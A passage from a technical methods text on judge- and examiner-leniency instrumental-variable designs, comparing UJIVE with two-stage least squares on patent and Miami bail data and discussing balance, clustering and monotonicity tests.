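| Later outcome | Ordinary regression | Two-stage least squares, examiner identities | Two-stage least squares, original leniency measure | UJIVE |
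|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies for another patent | 23.4 (0.6) | 23.2 (1.6) | 26.5 (2.3) | 17.3 (5.5) |
| Gets another patent | 22.3 (0.5) | 24.0 (1.4) | 25.0 (2.0) | 25.9 (5.0) |
| Has a later patent cited | 16.4 (0.5) | 17.3 (1.4) | 21.0 (2.0) | 18.3 (4.9) |

The UJIVE estimates support the original study's conclusion that a first patent leads to more inventions. For later patents and citations, two-stage least squares with examiner identities as instruments gives estimates about halfway between those from ordinary regression and UJIVE, as it would if $E[F]$ were about 2. For later applications, the two-stage least squares estimate is almost the same as the one from ordinary regression.

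Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues attribute these differences to bias, but the estimates alone are weak evidence for this, because none of the differences between ordinary regression and UJIVE is much larger than UJIVE's standard error. They also suggest that the original leniency measure may suffer from the bias that JIVE has with many controls. That bias would normally push the estimate for later applications below UJIVE's, but the estimate is 9 points higher than UJIVE's.

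The difference in precision is much clearer. UJIVE's standard errors are more than three times those of two-stage least squares with examiner identities. For later applications, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 to 28 points with UJIVE and from about 20 to 26 with two-stage least squares. The standard errors from two-stage least squares are too small because the noise that biases its estimates also makes examiners seem to differ more than they do. An algorithm's estimated error on marginal cases could look too precise for the same reason.

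### Checking that examiners received similar cases

If assignment is as good as random, lenient and strict examiners should receive similar applications. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues test this by running UJIVE with the outcome replaced by a feature fixed before assignment. Because this balance test uses the same estimator as the main analysis, any imbalance is on the same scale as the estimated effects. The test also avoids false signs of imbalance that can arise when researchers compare features with a separately constructed measure of leniency.

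Of the eight features tested, only the share of chemical patents was significantly related to leniency at the 5% level. This result suggests that lenient examiners received different applications, but eight independent tests would produce at least one such result about a third of the time even if applications were assigned at random.

Passing the test does not rule out differences in unrecorded features, and may only mean that the test is imprecise. The most useful feature is whether the European Patent Office approved the same invention, which directly indicates an application's quality. The estimate is close to zero, at 1.3 percentage points, but its standard error is 21.2 points because only 3,287 applications have a European decision. The test could therefore miss it if lenient examiners received much better or much worse applications.

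The test also misses differences between caseloads that are unrelated to leniency. Chyn and colleagues recommend comparing case features across individual judges when an analysis relies on stricter assumptions. This would also help with the intersected bounds in the bail study, where one judge with an unusually safe caseload could set the bound for everyone. With many judges, the standard F test for differences between caseloads is invalid and needs a correction.

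### Choosing controls and clustering

The analysis must control for the variables that make assignment as good as random, which for patents are the technology group and year. Some managers assign applications within their group by the last digit of the serial number, while others give each one to the first available examiner. The researchers assume that the set of examiners in a group changes little within a year.

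Choosing controls requires knowing how the patent office works, but an analyst can test whether finer controls change the result. A large change suggests that the original controls grouped applications that were not comparable, or that examiners' leniency varies by type of application. Even if the result barely changes, the controls may be insufficient, because a feature that affected assignment may be missing from the data.

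When Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues added the startup's state, venture capital funding and other features as controls, the estimated effect on later applications rose from 17.3 to 20.3 points. The increase is only about half a standard error, and the estimate became slightly less precise. Finer controls also leave fewer usable applications. Even with the original controls, the researchers had to drop 1,851 applications, such as those whose examiner had no others.

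Clustered standard errors treat related cases as a group. The groups should match how cases are assigned to decision-makers. The Patent Office assigns each application separately, so clustering is unnecessary there. If a court assigns every case in a shift to the same judge, the analyst should cluster by shift and leave out the whole shift when measuring the judge's leniency for any case in it. This reasoning does not justify clustering by judge, which some studies do.

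Chyn and colleagues show why this matters using 91,282 weekend bail cases heard by 146 judges in Miami-Dade County. They estimate the effect of pretrial release on the chance of conviction. UJIVE gives a reduction of 29.3 percentage points when it leaves out one defendant at a time. Leaving out the whole shift gives a reduction of 43.1 points, with a standard error of 20.3. Defendants on the same shift may be similar, for example because police were working in the same area, so leaving out only one of them can leave some selection bias in place. The difference between the two estimates is smaller than that standard error, so it could also be due to chance.

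No statistical result can replace knowing the assignment procedure. Comparing standard errors with and without clustering does not show whether clustering was necessary.

### Testing whether decision-makers share a ranking

The test in *Judging Judge Fixed Effects* builds on the fact that, under random assignment, exclusion and monotonicity, judges with the same leniency should have the same average outcome. More generally, if judges $a$ and $b$ have leniencies $p_a$ and $p_b$ and average outcomes $\bar Y_a$ and $\bar Y_b$, then

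$$|\bar Y_a-\bar Y_b| \le K\,|p_a-p_b|,$$

where $K$ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible outcomes. For a yes-or-no outcome, $K=1$. If one patent examiner approves 60% of applications and another approves 62%, the shares of their startups that apply again can differ by at most 2 percentage points, apart from chance. The appendix by Frandsen, Lefgren and Leslie shows that a stricter limit applies when the outcome is a yes-or-no label multiplied by the decision. The ratio of the two differences must then be between 0 and 1. The same limit applies to an algorithm's squared error.

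A rejection means that random assignment, exclusion or monotonicity fails, but it doesn't show which one. In Miami, the test rejected the assumptions at the 1% level because judges with similar release rates had conviction rates that differed by more than chance would explain. The judges may have ranked defendants differently or affected convictions other than through release, such as by appointing public defenders. The same test rejected monotonicity in several of the Massachusetts courts that Kolesár and colleagues reanalysed.

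If a test rejects the assumptions, the choice of another method depends on which assumption failed. Contraction and bounds remain valid if only monotonicity fails, but not if assignment or exclusion fails. If the judges' separate bounds do not overlap, monotonicity cannot be the only assumption that failed.

Passing the test is weak evidence of a shared ranking. The test allows the effect of a decision to change sharply between judges with slightly different leniencies, so it may miss real violations. Frandsen, Lefgren and Leslie offer a more powerful version that assumes a smoother relationship, but it needs more cases per judge. *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* (2024) proposes a test that uses all the available information, because tests that use only part of it can miss detectable violations.

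Even that test cannot detect a violation that does not show up in the data, like the one in the first two-judge example. The test from *Judging Judge Fixed Effects* is also less suitable for patents, because its statistical theory does not cover designs with many decision-makers.

### Checking for impossible shares

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues propose a test of average monotonicity, the weaker condition under which no case gets a negative weight. They create an indicator for a feature or outcome, multiply it by the decision and use the product as the outcome in UJIVE. If the indicator marks startups with venture capital, for example, the result estimates the share of marginal startups that had venture capital. If average monotonicity holds, this estimate must be between 0 and 1, apart from sampling error.

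A clear violation suggests that some cases have negative weights, unless assignment or exclusion has failed. Negative weights are more serious than a failure of ordinary monotonicity, because they can give the estimated effect the wrong sign. The radiologists' results failed a similar check.

The patent estimates pass this check, but the check can detect only severe problems. In São Paulo, where several judges voted on each case, the total negative weight was 0.09. With that much negative weight, even if every negatively weighted case had the feature, an estimated share could fall below zero only if fewer than about 8% of the positively weighted cases had it.

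Researchers can also check whether measured leniency predicts decisions in the expected direction within each group defined by recorded characteristics. Chyn and colleagues found a positive relationship in every group they examined in Miami, but the estimate for defendants charged with violent offences was only 0.07, with a standard error of 0.11. A negative relationship would be evidence against average monotonicity, and this estimate is too imprecise to rule one out. Judges could also disagree about people within a group because of facts missing from the records.

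### Comparing marginal cases with the whole population

Researchers can use the same method to check whether the marginal cases resemble the whole population on recorded features. They use UJIVE to estimate each feature's average among the marginal cases and compare it with the average among all cases. Because these features are recorded whatever the decision, researchers can estimate the marginal average separately from approved and rejected applications, then combine the two estimates. The table shows the results for patents, with standard errors in brackets.

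| Recorded feature | All applications | Marginal applications |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and related patents | 16.2% | 19.9% (3.1) |
| Electrical, computing and related patents | 41.0% | 41.5% (3.8) |
| Mechanical, materials and related patents | 44.5% | 39.5% (3.6) |
| Earlier rounds of venture capital | 0.12 | 0.16 (0.04) |
| Independent claims in the application | 3.73 | 3.66 (0.22) |
| Approved by the European Patent Office, where applicable | 37.2% | 20.1% (9.7) |

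None of the differences is statistically significant, and Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that their results probably apply to first-time applicants in general. The European decisions are a reason for caution, because they suggest that the marginal applications were weaker than average. The gap grows from 17 to 23 percentage points with the extra controls, and the larger gap is about twice its standard error.

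In Miami, the marginal defendants were charged with felonies and violent crimes less often than defendants overall. Only 28% faced a felony charge, compared with 52% of all defendants in the sample, and 5% faced a violent charge, compared with 21%. An algorithm's average error on these marginal defendants would provide little evidence about how well it predicts for people charged with violent crimes. An analyst could also compare the algorithm's predicted risk for the marginal defendants with its predicted risk for all defendants.

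The average for marginal cases also depends on how the estimator weights them. UJIVE gives each pair of decision-makers a weight proportional to their shares of cases and to the square of their difference in leniency. If all examiners handle equally many cases, a pair whose approval rates differ by 20 points counts four times as much as a pair whose rates differ by 10. A policy that encouraged every strict examiner to approve slightly more applications could affect a different mix of applications from the one this average reflects.

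The algorithm's errors may differ between never-labelled and marginal cases even when their recorded features are similar, because the decision-makers may have noticed differences that were not recorded. A further check is to order the decision-makers by leniency and estimate the algorithm's error on the marginal cases between each neighbouring pair. If the error stays about the same as leniency increases, it may also be similar for cases that nobody approves. But this check requires monotonicity between each pair, and Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues note that its statistical properties are not yet known for designs with many decision-makers or controls.
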